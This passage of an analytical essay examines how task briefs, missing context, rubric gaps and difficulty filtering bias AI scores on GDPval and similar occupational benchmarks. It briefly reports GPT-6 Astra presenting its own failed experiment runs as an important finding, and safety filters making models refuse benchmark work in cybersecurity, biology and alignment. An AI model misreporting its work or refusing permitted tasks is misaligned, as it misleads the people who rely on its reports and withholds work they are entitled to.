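Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, generalize from such results that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they explain a complex task. They state this rule in the description of a course that teaches the method, and the evidence in the table is narrower. The colonoscopy and cricothyrotomy studies each filmed only three experts. Sullivan and colleagues also had no accepted list of steps to use as a standard, so they built their own from a single analyst's interviews with the same three surgeons. Surgery also depends on hand movements, which may be harder to describe than office work.

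There is some evidence from desk work too. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, asked researchers with different levels of expertise to design simulated experiments, analyze the data and explain how they were solving the problems. Their explanations were "largely inaccurate", and inaccurate statements were more common when the thinking was more abstract. This work is much closer to a GDPval task than surgery is. But inaccurate explanations aren't necessarily incomplete, so the result doesn't give an office equivalent of the 70% figure.

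Prompting helps experts remember more. In the cricothyrotomy study, interview questions increased the share of steps experts described from 44% to 66%. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* also reports that surgeons who made heavy use of simulation while describing the procedure gave more complete descriptions. The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks worked from real work products and answered reviewers' questions, so they probably remembered more than someone describing a job from scratch would. A full cognitive task analysis of every task wouldn't be practical, because Sullivan and colleagues estimate that it takes 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise, or more than 200 hours for a typical seven-hour GDPval task.

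### How omissions affect the score

The surgeons in these studies were explaining how to do something, whereas a GDPval brief only has to specify what the result should be and include the materials. The grants brief, for example, doesn't need to explain how to design a good risk assessment, because that is the skill under test. So these studies don't show that GDPval briefs lack 70% of what they need.

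The tasks experts forget to include can make AI systems' scores too high or too low. Suppose a grants manager glances at an applicant's budget and immediately sees that something is wrong. This might be the most valuable thing the manager does that day, but it takes only ten seconds, and the manager is unlikely to remember it as a task. If AI systems are worse at noticing such problems, leaving them out of the test makes their scores too high.

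If the manager does write a brief but forgets to mention a fact the work depends on, the effect is the opposite. The author can still use that fact when making the human deliverable, which unfairly lowers the AI system's score. Reviewers should catch many of these omissions, but they will miss some when the fact seems obvious to everybody in the occupation.

Authors can also leave things out of a rubric. If a quality is so familiar to experts that they don't think to list it, a deliverable can lack it and still get full marks. This matters more when an automated grader relies on the rubric than it does for GDPval's headline scores, which come from human judges who compare whole deliverables and can object to anything they notice. Hua and colleagues found that the 54-point rubric for the grants task misses two requirements stated in the brief. It doesn't check that the tool works for all types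 of applicant. It also requires a yes/no question on every topic, although the brief makes an exception for conflicts of interest, so a deliverable that followed the brief could lose points.

### What is known about asking people to describe their jobs

Employers have been asking workers to describe their jobs for much longer than AI developers have. Industrial psychologists call the process job analysis, and employers use the results to set pay, plan training and select staff. *Social and Cognitive Sources of Potential Inaccuracy in Job Analysis* (Morgeson and Campion, 1997) lists 16 ways it could go wrong. Some are social, such as conforming to a group or trying to make a good impression. Others come from the limits of memory and attention, such as relying on mental shortcuts or having inadequate information.

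Several of the 16 errors that Morgeson and Campion describe could affect GDPval. Task authors learned from the same examples, and reviewers trained other reviewers, so both groups had at least an opportunity to conform. Morgeson and Campion warn that pressure to conform can make people agree more without making them more accurate, and that researchers may then trust the results too much. They also expect different problems when people produce information about a job, as GDPval's task authors did, and when people judge that information, as its reviewers did. Many of the 16 errors can affect producing information, and all of them can affect judging it.

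Morgeson and Campion drew much of their framework from other areas of psychology. They say they aren't trying to prove that the errors they list occur in job analysis or to estimate how large they are. The list is useful for knowing what to check, but it isn't evidence that any of these errors occurred in GDPval.

Later evidence raises a more specific doubt about very experienced authors. Morgeson, Spitzmuller and colleagues (2016), in *Pay Attention! The Liabilities of Respondent Experience and Carelessness*, asked professional managers to rate the detailed tasks in their jobs and the broader duties those tasks belong to. The two sets of ratings matched less well for managers with more experience of the work. Morgeson and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that experienced people judge a duty by a familiar mental category instead of thinking through its parts.

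They also cite an experiment in which people who had performed a task once were better at estimating how often its elements occurred than people who had performed it three times. In another study they cite, 57% of workers claimed to perform tasks that the researchers had made up.

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. That should make them very good at producing the human deliverables, but it may not help them remember what fills an ordinary week. The evidence for this is mixed. Experience had a modest effect on the managers' ratings, explaining an extra 4.7% of the variation on average, and some of the older studies that Morgeson and colleagues review found that it made little or no difference. None of these studies involved choosing tasks for a test. They give a reason to check the task writers' choices against records of how people spend their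 time, but they don't show that the choices were wrong.

### What the experts' ratings can show

The best evidence in GDPval's favor comes from the experts' own ratings of how representative the tasks are. Tasks in the gold subset averaged 4.5 out of 5. At least half scored 5, at least three-quarters scored 4 or more, and the lowest score was 2, so the high average doesn't depend on a few enthusiastic raters. The full set averaged 4.43.

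The experts who judged the deliverables also rated how clearly each brief was written, compared with what they would expect in real work. In the gold subset, they rated 89.07% of the tasks "well-specified", 8.28% underspecified and 2.66% overspecified.

These good results count against some easy criticisms. If the tasks were artificial puzzles, experienced professionals would probably have noticed. If authors had put far more detail in the briefs than any manager would provide, more than 3% should have been rated overspecified. OpenAI's paper also includes comments from experts in each of the nine sectors. A lawyer praised the "ambiguous fact patterns" in the legal tasks, and a finance expert thought that only someone with years of experience would fully understand some of the situations. OpenAI chose which comments to publish, but they suggest the briefs leave room for professional judgement.

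However, a task can be realistic without making up much of the job, as with the concierge's booking procedure. The raters also saw only the tasks authors wrote, so their ratings contain no information about work for which sᵢ is zero.

The review process also makes high ratings likely. Reviewers checked tasks for representativeness, authors revised them in response, and OpenAI left tasks that failed its quality thresholds out of the gold subset. The ratings therefore confirm that the reviews worked as intended, but they are weaker evidence about the choices authors made before review.

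A rater who calls a brief well-specified is saying that it is about as clear as a proper request should be, so the 89% figure doesn't measure how often workers receive such requests. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that workers often have to put effort into finding out what a real task involves, and GPT-5 did worse when they shortened the briefs. The rating also doesn't show that a brief contains only what a manager would have written. A manager can send a colleague two sentences because the colleague already knows the rest, while an author may need two pages to be equally clear to a stranger. A rater could fairly call both requests well-specified.

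OpenAI could have learned more by showing raters all 30 briefs for their occupation and asking what share of their hours they spend on work like this, and which important parts of the job are missing. The answers would also have relied on fallible memory, but they would have covered the work that nobody wrote up, and collecting them would have cost much less than sampling people's time.

### The grants task in a real agency

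Hua and colleagues recommend that test builders state the conditions of the work, including the materials and tools available, the person's role, and where the task begins and ends. They argue that the same activity becomes a different job when these conditions change. For instance, writing an assessment from a prepared file is different from searching a whole archive for the evidence, because whoever prepared the file has already decided which evidence matters.

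They base this partly on research into how people work together, including the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's study of ship navigation teams. In those teams, the knowledge needed to navigate was spread across several people, their instruments and their records. If office work is similar, some of what a brief leaves out is knowledge its author never had, so even a perfect memory would not have let them include it.

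The table compares the grants task with a plausible real version. Hua and colleagues identify the last two rows as parts of the wider grant workflow that the test omits. The other rows show what such a project would ordinarily involve.

| Part of the work | In the GDPval task | In a federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to make | The brief asks for a risk assessment tool | Somebody notices a problem and decides that a tool would solve it |
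| Finding the rules | The brief names the regulations, without attaching them | The manager also looks for agency policies and past audit findings |
| Consulting people | Nobody to ask | Reviewers, lawyers and program staff, who may disagree |
| Testing the tool | The task ends when the tool is finished | Reviewers try it on real applications and ask for changes |
| Fitting it into the workflow | Not required | The tool has to work with the rest of the grant review process |
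| Approval and records | Not required | Formal sign-off, archiving and an audit trail |

An AI system given the brief still has to find or remember the regulations, decide which risks matter and turn them into usable questions. In this version of their paper, Hua and colleagues classify the task only as design, not as both inspection and design. Inspection comes later, when somebody uses the tool to examine an applicant.

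Hua and colleagues call the missing sign-off and records a "scope boundary", a limit on what anyone should conclude from the score, rather than a flaw in GDPval, because OpenAI never claimed to test them. They reserve the term "evaluation gap" for cases such as the incomplete rubric, where a test doesn't check something that its own task or stated purpose requires. By this standard, the expert comparisons are valid evidence about the quality of a risk assessment tool, but not about whether an AI system could manage the grant review process. They looked closely at only one GDPval task, and say that conclusions about the whole benchmark would require a larger sample.

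We also don't know that AI systems would do badly at everything in the right-hand column. An AI system with access to the agency's software might be better than most people at archiving documents and keeping an audit trail, but getting reviewers and lawyers to agree on a form could be much harder for it. Leaving record-keeping out of the test might therefore lower its score, while leaving out negotiation might raise it, and the net effect could differ by occupation.

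A longer brief could supply some of what is missing, such as the agency's policies, a summary of last year's audit, or even notes from interviews with the reviewers. But the author would then have done the work of finding out what the reviewers thought and deciding which comments were worth including. If the real problem was that reviewers were ignoring the existing form because it took too long, the agency might not need a new tool. A brief that explained this would give away the most important part of the answer.

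## What happens to scores when the context has to be found

A GDPval brief gives an AI system much of what the task author knew about the job. OpenAI tested how much this helps GPT-5 by removing some of the background from the same tasks and comparing the scores.

### Shortening GDPval's briefs

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the briefs to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, or exactly how to format the deliverable. Experts judged GPT-5's work to be worse than with the full briefs, and the model struggled most with working out the context.

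This experiment is direct evidence that complete briefs raise an AI system's score. The tasks stay the same, so sᵢ in the formula for task selection bias doesn't change, and only the win rate wᵢ falls. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Patwardhan and colleagues plot the drop in a chart but don't state it in the text. They also used an earlier version of the gold subset, so the win rates don't match the headline ones, and they tested only one model, from 2025.

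The experiment also removed several kinds of information at once. If a brief no longer mentions which sheet of a workbook holds the sales figures, a careful worker can still find them. Choosing an approach is arguably part of the skill under test, so explaining it in the brief removes part of the test. But a worker can't learn by searching that the boss wants two pages instead of ten. They have to ask or guess, and GPT-5 had nobody to ask. The result doesn't show which of these omissions lowered its score most.

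Patwardhan and colleagues don't say which version of the brief the judges read. If the judges read the full version, GPT-5 could have lost comparisons for not following formatting instructions it never received. The short briefs may also be vaguer than most real requests, because experts rated 89% of the originals about as clear as they would expect at work.

### Deleting one fact at a time

Two experiments with similar designs measured the drop. Both were run at Scale AI, a company that sells data for training and testing AI systems. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with briefs that AI systems could already complete, used another AI system to pick out pieces of information that seemed important and hard to guess, and deleted one or two of them. The table shows the results for tasks that require a range of software tools. An AI system had three attempts at each task and succeeded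 if at least one passed. In the last column, it could also question a simulated user who knew the missing facts.

| AI system | Full brief | One piece deleted | Two pieces deleted | Two deleted, with a user to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 38.7% | 66.1% |
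| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 35.5% | 67.7% |

Three systems scored 100% because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those systems had already passed at least once. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were not used to select tasks, so their starting scores are more informative. Each score fell by about 40 points when one piece of information was missing.

An ordinary omission would probably lower scores by less than this. Pu and colleagues deliberately filled half of the set with deletions that had made every trial run fail. In another fifth, the AI systems reliably worked out what was missing and completed the task. The last column also suggests that much of the loss comes from having nobody to ask. Most office workers can ask somebody, so a short brief with no chance to ask questions is also unrealistic and could make AI systems look worse than they would be in an office.

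In a smaller comparison, Pu and colleagues found that vague wording could do more harm than leaving information out. When a brief mentioned "the file" without naming it, AI systems often picked one and continued confidently. They were more likely to notice that something was missing when the brief left it out entirely. This is worrying for office work, where people refer to "the file" all the time.

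Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied whether AI systems know when to ask for missing information. They took software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each. One database task requires a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks. When it had to get the missing facts by asking a simulated colleague, it solved 39.3%. On software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

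The design makes these drops large too. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that AI systems almost never passed without asking questions, and a system had to recover every missing fact to pass. The simulated colleague is also unusually unhelpful. It answers only questions about the missing facts and replies "irrelevant question" to anything else. A human colleague would often guess what the asker needed to know.

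Still, one of their findings probably applies to other kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An author who writes a complete brief has therefore already done some of the exploring needed to learn what to ask.

### Freelance projects with complete briefs

The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, consists mostly of projects that freelancers had already completed, rather than tasks written for a test. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding projects from other sources and filtering, they had 240, including architectural plans, video games, product designs and data analysis. The projects took people a mean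 of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

An AI system gets the brief and the input files. Human evaluators compare its deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, which makes it a kind of win-or-tie rate.

The best system at launch in October 2025, an AI agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The latest results are from July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the top score as 16.1%.)

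GPT-5.5 has a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. An obvious explanation is that GDPval's briefs include details that real clients leave out. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* partly attributed the gap at launch to this, contrasting GDPval's detailed descriptions with "underspecified" ones from freelancers.

But Mazeika and colleagues also took care to make their projects self-contained. The freelancer who had done each project provided a brief and files meant to contain enough information to complete it. The researchers followed up when something was missing, and left out work that required interaction with a client. Brand and Burnham classify both tests as supplying "only necessary information". If they are right, missing context can't explain much of the nearly 80-point gap between the two scores.

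A more likely cause is that the Remote Labor Index has a lot of 3D models, video, audio and graphic design, which are harder for AI systems than text. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's leaderboard page, reports that 45.6% of failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete deliverables, such as videos that stopped early. Faulty files and inconsistencies were the other common problems. An AI system could make any of these mistakes even if it had correctly identified what the client wanted.

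Project length doesn't explain the low scores either, at least within this test. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. On GDPval, success rates fell as tasks took people longer.

Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from changes in how the researchers ran the test. At launch, each AI system could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, and projects could run for up to 24 hours. The researchers had also added a second AI agent that criticized each deliverable so the first could improve it.

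### Tasks from a research group's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI systems on recurring tasks of Epoch AI's staff, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The systems had to gather context and use tools, as the staff do. It graded them against the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's criteria.

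This 65% is on a scale where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. It isn't a win rate, so it can't be compared with a line at 50%. Hong and colleagues say if a person had submitted any of these deliverables, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

The AI systems did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Critics of self-contained tasks would expect this, but the individual failures have several causes. In one case, Epoch provided plenty of examples of its graphic style, and Claude Fable 5.1 still produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. A new designer might learn a house style from similar examples, but the AI system didn't learn enough from them. In another case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with limits so tight that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures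 as an important finding. It judged its own results poorly, and a longer brief would have helped only if somebody had foreseen the mistake.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an earlier and more informal trial, shows the same mixture. In February, a researcher tried to hand over three tasks to AI systems, which failed at all of them. One was to write a newsletter article. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't know enough about the researcher's preferences, among other problems, so the researcher gave it around 40 comments over two rounds. These fixed some problems but left so many errors that the researcher would have preferred to start again. Another was to copy a finished article onto two websites, which takes very little background knowledge. The AI systems failed at this because they had trouble operating the web pages.

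Both trials lean toward work that AI can't yet do. The researcher picked difficult tasks on purpose in February, and Epoch dropped a simple charting task from the October set once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it. This difficulty filtering would lower the average score even if the AI systems had all the context they needed.

### Problems the client didn't mention

A client may not know what to ask for, so the worker has to notice which facts matter. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests this with 50 tax assignments, each with a client's request and a folder of records. The folders hold 1,789 files in total, with a median of 30 per assignment and a maximum of 123. The median task in GDPval's gold subset comes with one reference file, according to Patwardhan and colleagues.

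In one assignment, a client named Anna wants to know whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date would let her keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, because she would have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. But she moved out in August 2024, so a sale delayed past about the end of August 2027 would not qualify. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it every time. In another assignment, the client believes his company operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its field crews working in five states.

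Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best pass rate, at 10.8%, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* leaderboard puts GPT-6 Astra at 4.8%. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria for the assignment, and this standard has a large effect on the score. Suppose an assignment has 20 criteria and an AI system has an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. To pass, it must meet at least 19:

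chance of passing = 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.07

A system that gets four-fifths of the work right would pass about 7% of the time, so Surge AI's 10.8% pass rate doesn't mean that the AI system got nine-tenths of the work wrong. Epoch's 65% and Surge AI's 10.8% could therefore reflect work of similar quality. Surge AI's standard is still defensible, since a tax return with one serious error can be worse than no return.

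Surge AI also has a test in which each request comes with the complete spreadsheet it refers to. Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026), in *GDP.xlsx*, report a top score of 38.3%, by Gemini 4 Argon, even though an attempt must meet every criterion to pass. This is 27 points higher than the best tax score, as one would expect if finding and interpreting scattered records is hard. But the best system still failed most attempts when it had all the data. The two tests also differ in subject and in the number of criteria per task, so the gap doesn't measure how much missing context lowers scores.

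### Accountants without colleagues

Mercor's accounting study produced the opposite result. Twelve licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years' experience, worked through four month-end tasks simplified from Mercor's accounting test (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and fill in a table.

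The accountants scored about 37% on average, and the best of them scored about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

These tasks do require an AI system to find information, so searching through files alone can't be the main obstacle. But a well-defined request tells the worker what to look for. In Anna's case, the AI system already had the date she moved out and needed to realize that it mattered for a question she hadn't asked. This fits Epoch's results, although the tax and accounting tests also differ in subject and scoring.

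Barton, who doesn't claim that AI can replace accountants, points out that the tasks rewarded close attention to detail and precise instruction-following, which AI systems are best at, and left out client communication and knowledge built up on the job. Mercor had originally designed the tasks to trip up AI systems, with obscure requirements that built on one another, so missing a single number could ruin an accountant's score. The task authors expected a junior accountant to score only 30%.

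Surge AI and Scale AI, like Mercor, sell data or expert work to AI developers, and low scores help advertise it. This is a reason to be cautious about the tax results and Scale AI's experiments. Mercor's accounting result is harder to explain this way, because AI systems had no room left to improve on those tasks.

### What changes along with the context

The table lists the best reported scores. It includes AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026).

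| Test | What the AI system receives | How it succeeds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's accounting study | A well-defined request and files to search | Score is the share of criteria met | 100% |
| GDPval | A complete brief, usually with few files | Matches or beats the professional's deliverable | 84.9% |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | A real task with context to gather | Score is the share of criteria met | 65% |
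| GDP.xlsx | A request and the complete spreadsheet | Meets every criterion | 38.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete brief and the client's files | A client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | A request and records with unmentioned problems | Meets 95% of the criteria | 10.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Hundreds of files, emails and messages | Meets every criterion | 3% |

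Scores don't decline steadily as the work gets messier. The Remote Labor Index, with its complete briefs, is near the bottom, and the accounting tasks, with their folders of files, are at the top. The rows also differ in subject, file type, length of work and pass standard, and their scores come from different AI systems released at different times. Comparing rows can show that parity on GDPval doesn't carry over to other kinds of professional work, but with so many differences it can't show how much of the gap is due to context.

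Isolating the effect of context requires changing the information while keeping the task, the AI system and the scoring the same. Only the experiments that shorten briefs do this, and of those only OpenAI's uses GDPval tasks.

AA-Briefcase comes fairly close to measuring how having to find the context affects scores, because it allows a comparison within a single test. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects that each last several weeks and together include more than 25,000 Slack messages and 3,500 emails. Artificial Analysis worked out how many files an AI system must read to meet each criterion. The stronger systems met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the request and about 40% of those that required five or more files.

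This drop of 15 points is probably the most useful figure for ordinary office work, since the AI systems, the projects and the grading are the same on both sides of the comparison. The effect of searching alone may be smaller, because a criterion that draws on five files often requires harder analysis too. But the drop could also understate the difficulty of real work, because all the information here is somewhere in the files, while a worker might also need facts that nobody has written down. The 15 points can't be subtracted from a GDPval score, which is a win rate and not a share of criteria met.

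### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Newer systems are much more capable, and there are some signs that they cope better with incomplete information. On AA-Briefcase, the stronger systems' scores fell less than the weaker ones' as the number of files increased. Trinh and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that each solved 86.0% of database tasks when they had all the information. When they had to ask for some of it, the older GPT-5.3-Codex solved 5.3% and GPT-5.4 solved 17.3%. But on software tasks they did about equally badly, solving 2.0% and 1.3%.

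AI systems also seem able to learn to ask good questions. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask relevant questions, it completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one of their two domains to the other. If AI companies train for this at scale, the advantage that complete briefs give AI systems could shrink quickly.

The weakness at finding context hadn't disappeared by October 2026. Epoch's leading systems were still worse at open-ended work than at clearly defined work, and GPT-6 Astra still missed Anna's deadline five times out of five. Claude Opus found it every time, so not all recent systems share this weakness. Giving the newest systems the same shortened briefs that GPT-5 received would show more clearly whether it persists, but OpenAI's published experiment stops at GPT-5.

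### Whether people would do any better

People also do worse with less information, so a lower AI score on short briefs doesn't prove that full briefs favor AI. Short briefs could hurt both sides equally, which would leave parity unchanged. Patwardhan and colleagues report no human results for their short briefs. The human deliverables presumably came from the original task authors, who already knew the background.

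That comparison is still fair for some purposes. A test of whether an AI system could immediately replace someone who has been on a team for three years should count that person's knowledge of the workplace as an advantage. But a contractor or new employee would start with the same short request as the AI system, so a test comparing AI with them would need professionals who had never seen the full brief. Brand and Burnham note that self-contained briefs are more realistic for freelancers, since freelance projects come with much less context.

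Mercor's accountants were in a similar position to newcomers. Barton says the tasks were harder for them because they had no colleagues to ask and no accumulated knowledge of the company. Their result of 37% is a reason not to assume that professionals would do well where AI systems struggle. But no accountants did the same tasks with colleagues and background knowledge, so it's unclear how much of their difficulty came from missing context and how much from the traps in the tasks.

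Where the missing information is kept probably matters as well. If it is in a folder, an AI system may find it much faster than a newcomer would, as Claude Opus 5 did in the accounting tasks. Giving both a complete brief then removes that advantage, so the test could understate how well the AI system compares with a newcomer. If only a colleague knows the information, somebody has to realize it is missing and ask for it. Most professionals do this every day, but the AI systems that Trinh and colleagues tested were bad at it.

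OpenAI could test this by giving the short briefs to professionals who hadn't written them, and letting both the professionals and the AI systems ask the author questions. Patwardhan and colleagues value the work in a gold subset task at about $400 on average, based on median wages. One new human deliverable for each of the 220 tasks would therefore take about $88,000 of labor, plus the cost of judging and the authors' time.

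## How choosing tasks that models fail pushes scores down

GDPval's reviewers approve tasks that a stranger could complete from the brief, which probably raises AI systems' scores. Some test builders instead push scores down by keeping the tasks that current AI systems fail, a practice called difficulty filtering. Paying authors a bonus for every task that a leading model fails would have much the same effect, because they would look for awkward assignments and skip routine ones.

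When task authors choose tasks that models fail, s is high where w is low in the formula for task selection bias, so the covariance is negative and the score is below the true average.

### How much a filter can lower the score

Most of the tests in this section report how often an AI system completes a task, so w here is a pass rate instead of a win rate. Suppose a system's pass rate varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks in a job, for a true average of 50%. A test builder gives it n attempts at each task and keeps only the tasks it fails every time. A task with pass rate w survives with probability s = (1 − w)ⁿ, which gives:

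measured score = mean(s × w) / mean(s) = 1 / (n + 2)

Keeping only tasks that the system failed once lowers its expected score to 33%, and requiring three failures lowers it to 20%, although the system is no worse.

The score doesn't fall to zero, because some of the failures were bad luck and the system passes those tasks on another try. A second system that tends to fail different tasks loses less. If its failures had nothing to do with the first system's, it would still average 50%. The filter therefore lowers scores most for the system the builder used to choose tasks, and a later model can look like a bigger advance over that system than it really is.

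### Filtering from both ends

A builder can also drop tasks for being too hard, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues did in *OCCUBENCH* (2026). An automated pipeline of AI systems wrote its 382 tasks, which cover 100 work scenarios such as emergency triage and customs processing. During the test, another AI model simulates the workplace's software, so it makes up the reply when the system being tested looks up a patient.

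The pipeline ran each task several times. Hu and colleagues then dropped tasks that were always or never solved and kept each remaining task at the difficulty level with the lowest success rate.

The first two rules partly cancel out, because dropping tasks that models always solve lowers the average score and dropping tasks they never solve raises it. Keeping the hardest version of a task can only lower the average. If a task had three versions with success rates of 90%, 70% and 40%, choosing one at random would give 67% on average, while keeping the hardest would give 40%.

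Even so, GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of OccuBench's tasks, and the weakest of the 15 models completed 53.4%. Choosing tasks that models fail doesn't necessarily produce a very hard test, especially if the builder also removes every task that seems impossible. OccuBench has no human deliverables to compare with, so the 79.6% doesn't measure parity with professionals.

### Writing harder tasks for the same occupations

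In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a rare comparison between harder and easier tasks. They chose 35 occupations in which workers said they would like AI to take over some of their duties, and built two sets of 65 tasks. Tasks in the Main set involve more reasoning problems, more deliverables and more conflicts between files than those in the Easy set, which don't require searching the web.

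Models scored 26 to 31 points higher on the Easy set than on Main. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on Main, so it presumably scored between 65% and 70% on Easy. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest Main score, at 45.9%.

Li and colleagues designed the Easy tasks to be easier instead of sorting finished tasks by whether models failed them, so the gap doesn't directly measure the effect of difficulty filtering. Their one filter based on model results removed hard tasks. It kept a task only if several agents' attempts, taken together, satisfied more than 90% of the task's rubric. The gap still shows how much authors can change a score through the tasks they write, even with the same occupations and the same kind of scoring.

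Whether 38.9% is too low depends on which set is closer to the job. In Li and colleagues' example, a reporter in a GDPval task gets a packet of sources and has to produce an edited article. The JobBench reporter has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, identify high-risk communities, and put together an editorial package. Li and colleagues argue that the JobBench task is closer to real reporting because checking sources is the duty that reporters most want to hand over. If so, the Main set may correct a bias in GDPval instead of adding one. But reporters also edit articles from material that somebody has already checked. If half the job resembled each set, GPT-5.4's average would be about 52% to 54%.

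### Real projects that AI systems mostly fail

A low score doesn't prove that anyone filtered tasks for difficulty. In July 2026, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* reported that AI models had scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a UC Berkeley-led study by Sun, Han and colleagues. Experts contributed projects they had already completed, typically over days or weeks.

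Sun and colleagues require that a task match real professional practice, take an expert substantial time, and have a result that can be checked objectively. They do not require that AI systems fail it. Their requirements could still bias the score in either direction. The time requirement excludes small jobs such as applying a color filter to a video, which AI systems might do easily. The requirement for an objective check excludes open-ended requests such as designing a game with monsters, which might be harder for AI systems than reproducing an existing game.

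The best setup, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0% of the tasks. Sun and colleagues also divide the tasks into three overlapping tiers:

| Tier | Tasks | Best pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term, which current systems can partly complete | 67 | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum, which covers all 55 fields | 55 | 23.6% |
| Last-Exam, the hardest projects | 38 | 2.6% |

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues report results only for the hardest tier, where the average pass rate was below 1%. They describe this tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero, so quoting only that result has the same effect as filtering tasks for difficulty, even if nobody filtered the full set.

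The scoring is strict too. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file but got zero because the other two files were missing. This makes it important to know which figure a company is quoting. OpenAI's 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra matches the partial-credit score on an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, where the model's pass rate is 34.2%. (Snorkel AI is a data company that helped fund the test.)

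The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, uses 122 tasks instead of 147. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a pass rate of 45.9% and a partial-credit score of 77.4%. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 42.6%, eight points higher than on the archived board, and Claude Opus 5.5's was 43.4%, up from 38.2%. The change of tasks probably accounts for much of these increases. When the research group METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to measure AI capabilities, it acknowledged a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". But the best pass rate has nearly doubled since June, which is probably too large an improvement for the new task set to explain by itself.

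### Tasks aimed at the best systems

The best model scored 12% on the 206 tasks in GDPx, the SemiAnalysis test of high-return fields, and nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. Kan and colleagues, who worked with 14 specialized data companies, describe how hard it is to make finance or cybersecurity tasks that models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solve less than 20% of the time. They say it takes real expertise to make such tasks "hard for the right reasons".

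If every task in a test met that target, the models' average would be below 20%, however well they did on ordinary work in the same field. A zero in law therefore doesn't mean AI systems can't do legal work. Snorkel AI lists a top score of 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, another test of legal workflows.

Kan and colleagues are right to worry about why tasks are difficult, because selecting tasks that models fail also selects broken ones. Suppose 5% of draft tasks are impossible because of a missing file or a wrong answer key, and an AI system passes 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 drafts, it fails all five broken tasks and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Keeping only those 24 tasks raises the share of broken tasks from 5% to 21%.

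Even widely used tests contain many faulty tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026), a project that tests AI systems on command-line work, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks in May, and most of the systems it reran then scored higher. In a more extreme example, OccuBench, eight agents averaged 67.9% when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the workplace but 29.3% when GPT-5.2 did. In an emergency department task, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms. Claude Opus 4.6 sensibly moved a patient into one of them and failed because the rubric required a different room.

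Refusals can also lower scores. Kan and colleagues say that safety filters reduced the overall GDPx results of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they publish a second ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A refusal matters to a customer who needs the task done, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill.

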